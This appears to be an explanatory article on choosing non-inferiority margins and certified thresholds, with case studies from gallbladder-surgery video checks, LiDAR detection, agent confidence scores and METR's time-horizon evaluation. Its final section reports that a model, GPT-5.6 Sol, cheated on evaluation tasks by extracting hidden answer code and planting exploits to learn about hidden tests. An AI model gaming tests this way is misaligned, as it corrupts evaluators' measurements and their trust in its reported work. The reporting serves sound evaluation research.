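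Medical researchers have used non-inferiority tests for decades and still disagree about the margin, which is how much worse a new treatment can be and still pass. EFSPI, a federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, asked the US Food and Drug Administration to drop a requirement to decide how much of an existing drug's benefit a new one must preserve, calling the decision subjective. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the agency's final guidance did not provide a new definition. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a 2024 review, found that only half of published trials justified their margin. It also cites earlier work in which margins were often larger than the benefits seen in trials of heart treatments. With a margin that large, a new treatment could pass even if it had none of the old one's benefit.

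Typical margins are wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found that the median margin in 112 trials with yes-or-no outcomes corresponded to an odds ratio of 0.57. If the standard treatment helps 80% of patients, a new treatment that helps only about 70% would still fall within that margin.

A margin that looks small in percentage points can allow a large relative increase in failures. Qwen's correct-advice version, with reasoning on, gave a non-aligned answer to 3.4% of the self-interest questions. A 5-point margin would allow that rate to reach almost 8.4%, about two and a half times as high. An evaluator can make this clear by stating the margin as additional failures, here up to 50,000 per million answers, and asking the people who would bear the consequences to approve it before the test.

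Small losses can also add up over successive updates, a problem drug researchers call biocreep. If five updates each lower the aligned rate by 4 points, the fifth version will be 20 points worse than the original, even though each update could pass a sufficiently large test against its predecessor with a 5-point margin. To catch this, the evaluator also has to compare every update with the original model.

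## Setting a surgical video threshold from the failing cases

A non-inferiority margin limits how far an average may fall. A threshold that sorts single cases instead needs a limit on the share of failing cases that may pass, and an evaluator can set the threshold from the scores of known failing cases. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, compared several ways of setting such a threshold for videos of gallbladder surgery, where passing a failing case could contribute to an injury.

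### The check before the first clip

When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, they clip and cut the duct and the artery attached to it. Mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can cause a life-threatening injury, as *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) notes. To avoid this, surgeons first establish the "critical view of safety", which has three criteria. They must clear fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle beside the gallbladder, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Reviews of surgical videos have found that surgeons often believe they have reached this view when they have not, so an automated second check could help.

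Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 videos from the SAGES CVS Challenge, a competition for AI models that recognise the three criteria. Three raters from a pool of 20 experts judged each video, which covers the 90 seconds before the first clip. *MOSaiC* (2023), which describes the annotation software, says the organisers ran a training school for raters and kept the ratings blind because experts differ in how they judge the view.

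A view counts as sufficient if at least two of the three raters mark each criterion as met. By this standard, 205 of the 700 training videos were sufficient and 495 were insufficient. In 135 of the insufficient videos, one rater had marked all three criteria as met. Xiang and colleagues call these videos "disputed" and the other 360 "clear".

The AI model scores each second of video for how likely it is that all three criteria are met. To ignore brief spikes, the system takes the lowest score of the last three seconds and confirms the view when this value first reaches the threshold. The highest of these values over the 90 seconds therefore determines whether the system ever confirms the view in that video.

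If the system confirms an insufficient view, it may reassure a surgeon who is about to cut the wrong structure. This false confirmation is a false positive, because a confirmation counts as the positive result here, unlike in a test that looks for failures. If the system fails to confirm a sufficient view, the surgeon only has to look again, although surgeons may start to ignore a system that rarely confirms anything.

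### Separate averages and single videos

The AI model separates sufficient from insufficient videos with an AUC of about 0.84. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, the group averages would be 1.4 standard deviations apart. With 205 and 495 videos, the 95% confidence intervals for those averages would stop overlapping at 0.22 standard deviations, so a chart would show a wide gap between them. Yet a threshold halfway between the averages would confirm 24% of insufficient videos as sufficient.

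Disputed videos are even harder to separate from sufficient ones. The AUC between the two groups is 0.69, which corresponds to a distance of 0.7 standard deviations between their averages. A threshold halfway between those averages would confirm 36% of disputed videos. Averaging across operations cannot reduce this error because the system decides about one operation at a time.

### Youden's threshold and unequal costs

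Youden's threshold maximises sensitivity plus specificity. In the surgical task, sensitivity is the share of sufficient videos that the system confirms, and specificity is the share of insufficient videos that it does not confirm. If the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, Youden's threshold is the midpoint between their averages.

The sum gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. If the errors have different costs, the cheapest threshold is the score x at which

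f_acceptable(x) / f_failing(x) = (N_failing × C_failing) / (N_acceptable × C_acceptable)

Here f is the density of scores in each group, N is the number of cases, and C is the weight given to misclassifying one of them. Youden's threshold corresponds to a ratio of 1. If a false confirmation is weighted ten times as heavily as a failure to confirm a sufficient view, the ratio for 495 insufficient and 205 sufficient videos is 24. Under the normal model, the threshold with the lowest total weighted error would confirm only 6% of sufficient videos and 0.15% of insufficient ones, compared with 76% and 24% at the midpoint.

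When critical cases are rare, maximising accuracy can misclassify even more of them than Youden's threshold does. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the two groups' averages are two standard deviations apart and the critical cases are half as common as the others. The threshold with the fewest total errors misclassifies 25.7% of the critical cases, compared with 16% for Youden's threshold. A threshold set to limit this error to 5% misclassifies 36% of the other cases.

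On the surgical training videos, Youden's threshold confirmed 32% of insufficient videos and 56% of disputed ones. It also confirmed 78% of sufficient videos, but more than half of those confirmations came before a majority of raters could see all three criteria. Only 35% of sufficient videos were confirmed on time.

### A limit that holds on average

Few people could defend an exact price for a bile duct injury. A conformal rule avoids the need for one by limiting the share of failing cases that may pass. The evaluator chooses a limit α and sorts the scores of n failing examples from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

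k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new case passes only if it scores above this threshold.

If a new failing case comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The new case passes only if it takes one of the top five places out of 100, which has a probability of 5%. The scores do not have to be normally distributed, and the calculation does not use the acceptable cases.

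The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples the evaluator might have drawn. The evaluator has only one set, and the threshold set from it may be too low. By the binomial distribution, 44% of such sets give a threshold that lets more than 5% of failing cases through, and nearly 10% give one that lets more than 8% through.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using a similar rule that picks the lowest threshold exceeded by at most 5% of the failing examples in the sample. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each. The threshold kept the true error below 5% in only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

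### Why the stronger promise needs 59 failing examples

Neyman–Pearson classification limits the rate of the more serious error and minimizes the other error within that limit. Tong and colleagues' version keeps the serious error within its limit with a stated confidence, so an evaluator can say, for example, with 95% confidence that the threshold lets through at most 5% of failing cases.

The strictest threshold this method can set is the highest score among the n failing examples. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all failing cases exceed. The threshold lets through more than 5% of failing cases only if it is below t, which means that all n examples scored below t. Each independent example does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% with 58 examples and 4.8% with 59, so an evaluator needs at least 59 failing examples to make the promise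 by this method.

| Largest share of failing cases that may pass | Failing examples needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

With more examples, the threshold can be lower than the highest failing score. If the evaluator has 99 examples and wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit, the threshold is the 98th smallest score, while the conformal rule would use the 95th.

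The developer must not have used these examples to train the score. Tong and colleagues' method uses half of the failing examples for training and the other half for the threshold, so it needs 118 in total. In one of their applications, a forecast of mass killings by governments, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded such an event. That left 30 for the threshold, enough for a 10% limit at 95% confidence but not for a 5% limit. The guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, but a poorly trained score will reject more acceptable cases.

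### How an average limit hides disputed cases

Xiang and colleagues set the limit at 10%, and on the training videos the conformal rule confirmed 9.9% of insufficient videos. But it confirmed 21% of disputed videos and only 6% of clear ones.

The AI model learns from expert ratings, so it tends to give high scores to views that many experts would accept. The insufficient videos that pass are the ones with the highest scores, and many of those are disputed. Xiang and colleagues prove a stronger result for when the three raters are drawn at random from the pool. Among all rules with the same overall rate of false confirmations, the one that confirms the most sufficient videos also confirms the most disputed ones.

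A more accurate model can therefore make the problem worse. Disputed videos make up 27% of the insufficient ones. If a better model cuts the false confirmation rate for clear videos from 6% to 3%, and the developer keeps the overall rate at 10%, the rate for disputed videos must rise from 21% to 29%.

The empirical support for this effect is weaker than the proof. Across 11 versions of the AI model, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos. The rank correlation was 0.89, but the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, though, the less accurate of two models confirmed more disputed videos. The proof covers models that differ only in how noisily they recover the experts' judgement, but real models also differ in other ways.

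Some disputed videos may show a sufficient view and be disputed only because they drew two strict raters. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a majority of the whole expert pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that the conformal rule confirms. On that estimate, the other 44% of these apparent errors reflect the choice of raters, although the figure depends on a fitted model. They argue that a new panel of three would still reject 57% of the confirmed disputed videos, and that a safety check should not confirm a view that an independent panel would probably reject.

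### Limits for each group

The system cannot use a separate threshold for disputed videos because nobody knows during an operation whether experts would disagree. Xiang and colleagues instead use one threshold for all videos, set high enough to protect each group, and call this method certified confirmation. They need to know which videos are disputed only when they set the threshold.

For each candidate threshold, the evaluator counts how many videos in a group would be falsely confirmed, then calculates the probability of a count that low or lower if the group's true rate were 10%. The threshold is accepted only if this probability is at most 10%. In a group of 135 disputed videos, at most eight may be falsely confirmed. If the true rate were 10%, there would be a 6.9% chance of eight or fewer false confirmations and a 12.2% chance of nine or fewer. The evaluator must therefore keep the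 measured rate below 6% to have 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%.

The final threshold is the lowest one that passes this test for all insufficient videos, for the disputed ones, and for six groups defined by country or equipment vendor. It must also limit premature confirmations in sufficient videos. If any of these groups has fewer than 22 examples, no threshold qualifies and the system never confirms. Endoscapes2023, another public set of surgical videos, has only 20 disputed development cases, too few for the method at this limit. The 135 disputed SAGES videos would be enough for a 5% limit but not a 1% limit.

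The table compares the rules on the training videos. For each comparison, Xiang and colleagues set the threshold on four-fifths of the videos and tested it on the rest.

| Rule | Insufficient videos confirmed | Disputed videos confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed too early | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's threshold | 31.9% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| Estimated probability above 0.5 | 5.7% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 25.4% |
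| Conformal, overall limit | 9.9% | 20.7% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| High-probability, overall limit | 8.1% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 33.2% |
| Conformal, limit for each group | 3.4% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| High-probability, limit for each group (certified) | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.9% | 10.7% |

Requiring greater confidence in the overall limit lowered the rate for disputed videos only from 20.7% to 17.8%. Adding a limit for each group halved the rate, even under the conformal rule. But the group-wise conformal rule meets its limits only on average. When Xiang and colleagues reset the thresholds on 1,000 resampled sets of training videos, this rule broke at least one limit in 32% of the sets, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

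### Results on the test videos

Xiang and colleagues fixed the models, thresholds and analysis before they downloaded the labels of the 300 test videos, and evaluated the thresholds once. The conformal rule with an overall limit confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos (10.5%), close to its target. It confirmed eight of the 39 disputed videos (21%). If the true rate were 10%, a result at least this high would occur 3.7% of the time. Most raters had found that five of these eight videos did not show exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The other three failed the criterion on clearing the triangle.

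The certified rule confirmed seven insufficient videos, two of them disputed. The 95% intervals for the disputed rate, 9% to 37% at the lower threshold and 1% to 17% at the higher one, overlap, so an evaluator using the overlap rule would find no difference. But both thresholds were applied to the same scores, so raising the threshold can only remove confirmations, and here it removed six of the eight disputed ones.

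Two out of 39 does not establish that the certified rule met its guarantee, because the one-sided 95% upper bound is 15%. If the true disputed rate were 20%, the planned test would have detected the violation only 38% of the time. For one equipment vendor, the certified rule confirmed five of 36 insufficient videos (14%), which is also compatible with a true rate below 10%. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes independent videos from an unchanging source. Videos from the same hospital resemble each other, and the test set contained fewer disputed videos than expected.

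The stricter certified rule confirmed six of the 62 sufficient videos on time (10%), while the conformal rule confirmed 22 (35%). In a comparison added after the results were known, the group-wise conformal rule confirmed 11 (18%). Its only errors in that group were the same two disputed videos or an equal number of others.

Confirmations were also no more reliable under the certified rule. Of the 54 videos that the conformal rule confirmed, 29 (54%) were sufficient, compared with eight of the 15 (53%) that the certified rule confirmed, with a Wilson interval from 30% to 75%. Both rules limit the share of insufficient videos that pass, not the share of confirmations that are wrong. The share of wrong confirmations also depends on how many sufficient videos there are and how many of them pass. Xiang and colleagues tried to limit that share to 30% but found no threshold that would do so with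 the required confidence.

### Overlap as lost usefulness

An evaluator who follows the overlap rule and sets the threshold between the two groups' averages may not know how many failing cases will pass. Once the evaluator limits that number, the overlap between the groups determines how many acceptable cases the system rejects. Developers can easily see when it rejects too many, because a system that rarely confirms anything is of little use.

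For two normal groups with equal spread, the share of acceptable cases that pass is Φ(d − z). Here d is the standardised difference between the group means, and z is 1.645 if at most 5% of failing cases may pass, or 2.326 if at most 1% may pass.

| AUC | d | Acceptable cases that pass, 5% limit | Acceptable cases that pass, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.567 | 0.24 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
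| 0.76 | 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.92 | 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% |

The surgical results roughly follow this formula, which predicts that 28% of sufficient videos can pass with an AUC of 0.69 against disputed videos and a 10% limit. The best threshold Xiang and colleagues could find in hindsight on the test videos confirmed 24%, including early confirmations. The certified rule confirmed 13%, because it needs a safety margin and has other limits to satisfy.

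A more lenient limit would make the system more useful. On the training videos, raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the certified rule's on-time confirmations from 11% to 28% of sufficient videos, but also increased its disputed rate from 5% to 14%. A better AI model could improve usefulness without raising the disputed rate, but only up to a point, because whether a view is sufficient or disputed can depend on which raters judged it. Xiang and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model of the experts' opinions would confirm only about two-thirds of sufficient videos at the 10% limit.

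### Confidence scores that barely discriminate

A score with an AUC near 0.5 gives an evaluator no useful threshold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores from asking AI agents how confident they were that they had completed a task. A company couldn't rely on these scores to decide which work to accept and which to send to a person.

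They tested 15 models on GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They measured the calibration of the agents' stated confidence and its discrimination (the AUC between successful and failed runs). Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These results are more mixed than Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests when it says that discrimination "stagnates".

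The table gives results for three models on the airline tasks, from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages. Princeton University's *Methodology* defines the calibration score as 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The last column shows the Brier score of an agent that always stated its own success rate as its confidence, and so could not distinguish successes from failures.

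| Model | Tasks completed | Calibration | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

GPT-5.2's AUC of 0.567 is barely above chance, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.67 even if all five runs of each of the 26 tasks were independent. Moving the threshold therefore changes how many runs a company accepts but hardly improves their quality. If the company sets a threshold that accepts only 5% of failed runs, then under the normal model it would accept 8% of successful runs and about 7% of all runs. Of the accepted runs, 29% would still be failures, compared with 40% if the company accepted every run.

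GPT-5.5 has a higher AUC, and the same threshold would accept about 21% of its successful runs. But its Brier score is almost the same as constant confidence would get, so much of its advantage over GPT-5.2 on this measure comes from completing more tasks. Model settings may also matter. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, from an earlier edition of the results, gives an AUC of 0.747 at the highest reasoning effort.

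A company in this position needs a better score. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, training raised the AUC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of the gain came from how far the model was into the task. In two of the environments, the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. After Hathidara removed their influence, the AUC was 0.63–0.81.

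When Hathidara trained the model on its own live attempts in one environment, the AUC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. The trained model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, which a company needs to do when deciding whether to accept a particular run.

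## Carrying a LiDAR threshold into new conditions

A threshold set from known cases limits errors only among new cases that resemble them. But a car tested in clear weather will also drive in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined how well a threshold works after such a change. They used neural networks that locate other cars in point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

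Such a detector can cause an accident without any component failing, for example if it reports a car that isn't there and the vehicle brakes. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, and leaves component faults to another standard. It calls this field safety of the intended functionality. The standard requires developers to evaluate how a system responds to conditions that could trigger a hazard, which may include rain. But according to Patel and Jung, its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment.

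### What the uncertainty score measures

Patel and Jung trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points. The detector reports a car if at least three of them draw overlapping boxes around the same spot. It then calculates two uncertainty scores:

spatial score = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

existence score = 1 − average confidence of the four networks

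The overlap of two boxes is their shared volume divided by their combined volume. If three boxes have pairwise overlaps of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the spatial score is 0.3. If the networks that produced those boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth network finds nothing, which counts as 0, the existence score is 0.4.

The system uses one of the two scores and rejects any detection that scores above a threshold. A detection is correct if its box sufficiently overlaps a car that human annotators marked. The error measure is the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, averaged over all frames.

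A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero error, so a threshold that rejects almost everything can meet any error limit. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts. When the threshold rejects a correct detection, the vehicle's planning software never receives that detection of a real car.

### Selecting a threshold

The developer chooses the threshold on one part of the data and tests it on another. Patel and Jung check candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each one, they ask how likely an average error this low would be if the true error were above the limit α. The candidate passes if this probability is at most 5%.

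They calculate it with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which assumes that the frames are independent and that each frame's error lies between 0 and 1, but not that the errors follow any particular distribution. It combines two mathematical inequalities and uses whichever gives the smaller value:

p = min{exp(−n × h), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nâ⌉)}

h = â ln(â/α) + (1 − â) ln((1 − â)/(1 − α))

Here n is the number of frames, â is the smaller of the measured average error and α, e is about 2.718, and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α. With 1,500 frames and a limit of 10%, a candidate passes if its measured error is at most about 8.3%. With only 68 independent units, the error must be at most about 2.4%.

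Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Patel and Jung avoid this by testing candidates in order, stopping at the first one that fails, and using the one before it. They would choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe candidate passed its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

### Testing it in another condition

Patel and Jung then apply the unchanged threshold to test data from the new condition and calculate a 95% interval for the error. The target applies there if the interval's upper bound is at or below the limit, and does not apply if the lower bound is above the limit. Otherwise the result is undetermined, as with the three-outcome pass mark in AusClinBench.

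The test data must be separate from the data used to select the threshold, because the threshold may have passed on those data partly by luck. The test samples must also be independent of one another, and consecutive video frames are not. In nuScenes, one of the two public driving datasets in the study, annotated frames are half a second apart and each recorded scene lasts about 20 seconds, so a scene provides about 40 frames with mostly the same cars, road and weather.

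Counting these frames as independent makes the interval too narrow, as with the paraphrased questions in Kaplan's drift test. Dividing them at random also puts nearly identical frames into both the selection and test data. When Patel and Jung divided the nuScenes frames at random, none of 112 tests of a threshold in its own condition found that it exceeded the limit. When they kept whole scenes together, five of 113 did.

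### How many transfers reached a verdict

Patel and Jung moved thresholds between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between the nuScenes and KITTI datasets. They tested both directions and both scores, with five random splits of the data and limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. This gave 240 results.

| What counts as independent | Target applies or does not apply | Undetermined, or no threshold selected |
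|---|---|---|
| Each frame | 168 | 72 |
| Each recorded sequence | 5 (all "applies") | 235 |

Only the sequence-level results are valid, and they are inconclusive on almost every question. The frame-level results show where thresholds probably fail, but they make the evidence look stronger than it is. At the 1% limit, the target did not hold in any of the five divisions only when Patel and Jung moved a spatial-score threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. The same happened in one division for one change of distance and in three for another. At 10%, thresholds moved to far distance or into rain failed in at least four divisions for at least one of the scores, while those moved in the opposite direction met the limit in all five. Patel and Jung also tried limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, but had too few frames to select any threshold.

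Meeting the limit did not make a threshold useful. At 1%, the transferred thresholds that met it accepted at most 29% of correct detections.

### Why a threshold can fail when the AUC does not fall

The table shows four transfers in which the target did not apply at the 10% limit. The AUC here measures how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones.

| Transfer | Score | AUC | Wrong detections before filtering |
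|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the measured error rose from 9% to 17%, although the score separated correct from wrong detections about as well as before. Most of the explanation is that there were more wrong detections to begin with. If w is their share before filtering and w′ their share among all accepted detections, then

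w′/(1 − w′) = r × w/(1 − w)

where r is the fraction of wrong detections that the threshold accepts divided by the fraction of correct ones. In clear weather, w was 33% and w′ was 12%, so r was about 0.28. With the same r and a w of 42%, the formula predicts a w′ of 17% in rain, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The error measure rose more, from 9%, because it averages over frames and a wrong detection counts for more in a frame with few accepted detections.

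The median spatial score of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold chosen on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections instead of 8%. The KITTI test also used a different detector, trained on KITTI, so it does not show how a single detector would behave in a new place. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

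The overlap rule would have missed all of these failures. With enough data, the intervals for correct and wrong detections would be separate both in clear weather and in rain, so the evaluator would not learn that the threshold lets through too many errors in rain. If the evaluator sampled only clear weather, the intervals would contain no information about rain.

### Exact bounds for an image classifier

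Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, set thresholds for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The system accepts a classification if its uncertainty score is low enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a person or a slower model. Each accepted classification is either right or wrong, so Gogulapati could use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. If k of m accepted classifications are wrong, the upper bound U is the error rate for which

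P(Bin(m, U) ≤ k) = δ

where δ is the accepted probability that the true rate is higher than U.

Gogulapati compared 315 rules, combining five uncertainty scores, 21 candidate thresholds for each score, and three sizes of calibration set. Dividing the total error probability of 5% equally among the rules gives each a δ of about 0.016%. All 315 bounds then hold at once with probability at least 95%, so the evaluator can pick any rule after seeing the bounds.

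Correcting for the choice among 315 thresholds raises the upper bounds on the error rate. In one case, 15 of 846 accepted classifications were wrong, or 1.8%. The upper bound is 4.0% with the correction, but would be about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance. To certify a 5% limit, a rule with no errors needs 171 accepted examples with the correction, instead of 59 without it.

A rule qualified if it accepted at least 20 calibration examples and its upper bound was at or below the limit. The minimum of 20 made no difference, because even 20 examples without an error give an upper bound of 35%, which is above the limit. Gogulapati chose the qualifying rule that accepted the most examples. If no rule qualified, the verdict was "not certified" and the system accepted nothing. Gogulapati reported the error rate in that case as undefined, because reporting zero would make a system that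 never answers look perfect.

With 250 calibration images and a 5% limit, a score based on the classifier's probabilities qualified and accepted 71% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.65%. A score based on an image's distance from typical members of its category did not qualify. With 1,000 calibration images, the probability-based score accepted 85% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05%. The distance-based score also qualified but accepted only 62%.

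### Certified thresholds on shifted data

Gogulapati tested ShiftGuard only on unaltered images and, despite the name, makes no claim about shifted ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports tests on corrupted versions of images from the same dataset. As the corruption worsened, the classifiers' confidence became less reliable for deciding which images to accept.

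Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested certified thresholds for a system that detects AI-generated images. They wanted at most 20% of the images it accepted as real to be fake. They set Clopper–Pearson thresholds using images from four generators and tested them on images from three others. The share of fakes exceeded the limit in 6% of trials, within the 10% that the method allows. But the result depended on which generators were new. In a larger set of trials, the share never exceeded the limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of trials with two of them, and in every trial with all three.

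Certified thresholds for language models can fail in the same way. In *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models chose between fixed options and could decline to answer when uncertain. The tests covered nine kinds of changed data and three training runs. With a certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in five of 27 tests for a small model and three for a larger one. With thresholds based only on the probability of the model's preferred answer, the counts were 15 and five. On two of the new tasks, 30 to 60% of the small model's answers were wrong even when it was most confident, so no threshold could have accepted many answers safely.

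### Retesting, separate thresholds and monitoring

The most reliable remedy is to test the threshold in each new condition, but this can take a lot of data. For a 1% limit, Patel and Jung's method needs at least 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and 368 to test one, even if none contains an error. The nuScenes validation set has 24 daytime rain scenes. A developer can calculate the required number of sequences before recording, and record in rain more often than the car would normally encounter it.

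Looser limits need less data. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) suggests a hospital might be able to reset the thresholds for some organs with about 25 of its own scans, although other organs would still need manual review. *TRUST* (2026), a breast-screening study, used 20% of the cases from a new dataset to set the threshold and the rest to test it.

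A separate threshold for each condition can correct a shift in the scores, such as the one between nuScenes and KITTI. But if correct and wrong detections are harder to tell apart, as they are at long range, any threshold that meets the limit will reject more correct detections. The car must also recognise the condition while driving. It can get the distance from the detected box, but it needs another sensor or signal to detect rain, and that can be wrong too.

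Using the strictest threshold everywhere avoids this problem but can make the system almost useless. In Zhou and Wang's simulation with groups of differing difficulty, it reduced violations of a 10% limit from 27% of trials to 1%, but also reduced the share of cases the system accepted from 62% to 2%.

Monitoring can warn of a change before anyone has labelled new data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the uncertainty of an image classifier's predictions and at most 50 normal images for comparison. A monitor can detect only changes that affect what it tracks. When the only change was in how often each answer was the correct one, Saeed and colleagues detected 95 to 99% of the shifts by counting how often the model chose each answer, while monitors based on the model's confidence missed them.

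Patel and Jung have not yet tested whether monitoring the uncertainty scores would detect the change in rain. The median scores of correct and wrong detections each moved by at most 0.03, so the main sign of the change would be a larger share of high scores overall. An alarm would still not show whether the error exceeded the limit. Patel and Jung recommend treating rain as an unverified condition until the developer has tested the threshold on labelled data from rain.

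## What METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out

In the LiDAR study, annotators had marked every car, so the researchers could count wrong detections the same way in every condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had no agreed way to count results when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated in many of its runs (METR, 2026). The estimate of Sol's ability changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scores those runs. The confidence interval around a single estimate does not include that uncertainty.

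### From task length to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

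P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is 50%.

A model's chance of success on an individual task at its horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information about the horizon than single runs of six different tasks.

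### The same runs under three scoring rules

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software.

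| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the runs biases the estimate upwards if Sol cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

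The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR reported in a 2025 paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years.

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 60 runs at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves the task in 12 runs, fails in 24 and cheats in 24. Rearranging METR's curve gives a horizon of

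H = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the success rate. The table treats the runs as independent and takes β as known.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12/60 = 20% | 12% to 32% | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Discarded | 12/36 = 33% | 20% to 50% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Successes | 36/60 = 60% | 47% to 71% | 24 hours | 36 hours |

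The first and last intervals come from the same runs of the same model, and they fail to overlap only because the scoring rules differ. The middle interval overlaps both of the others, but the choice of rule still matters. More runs would narrow all three intervals without showing which rule is right.

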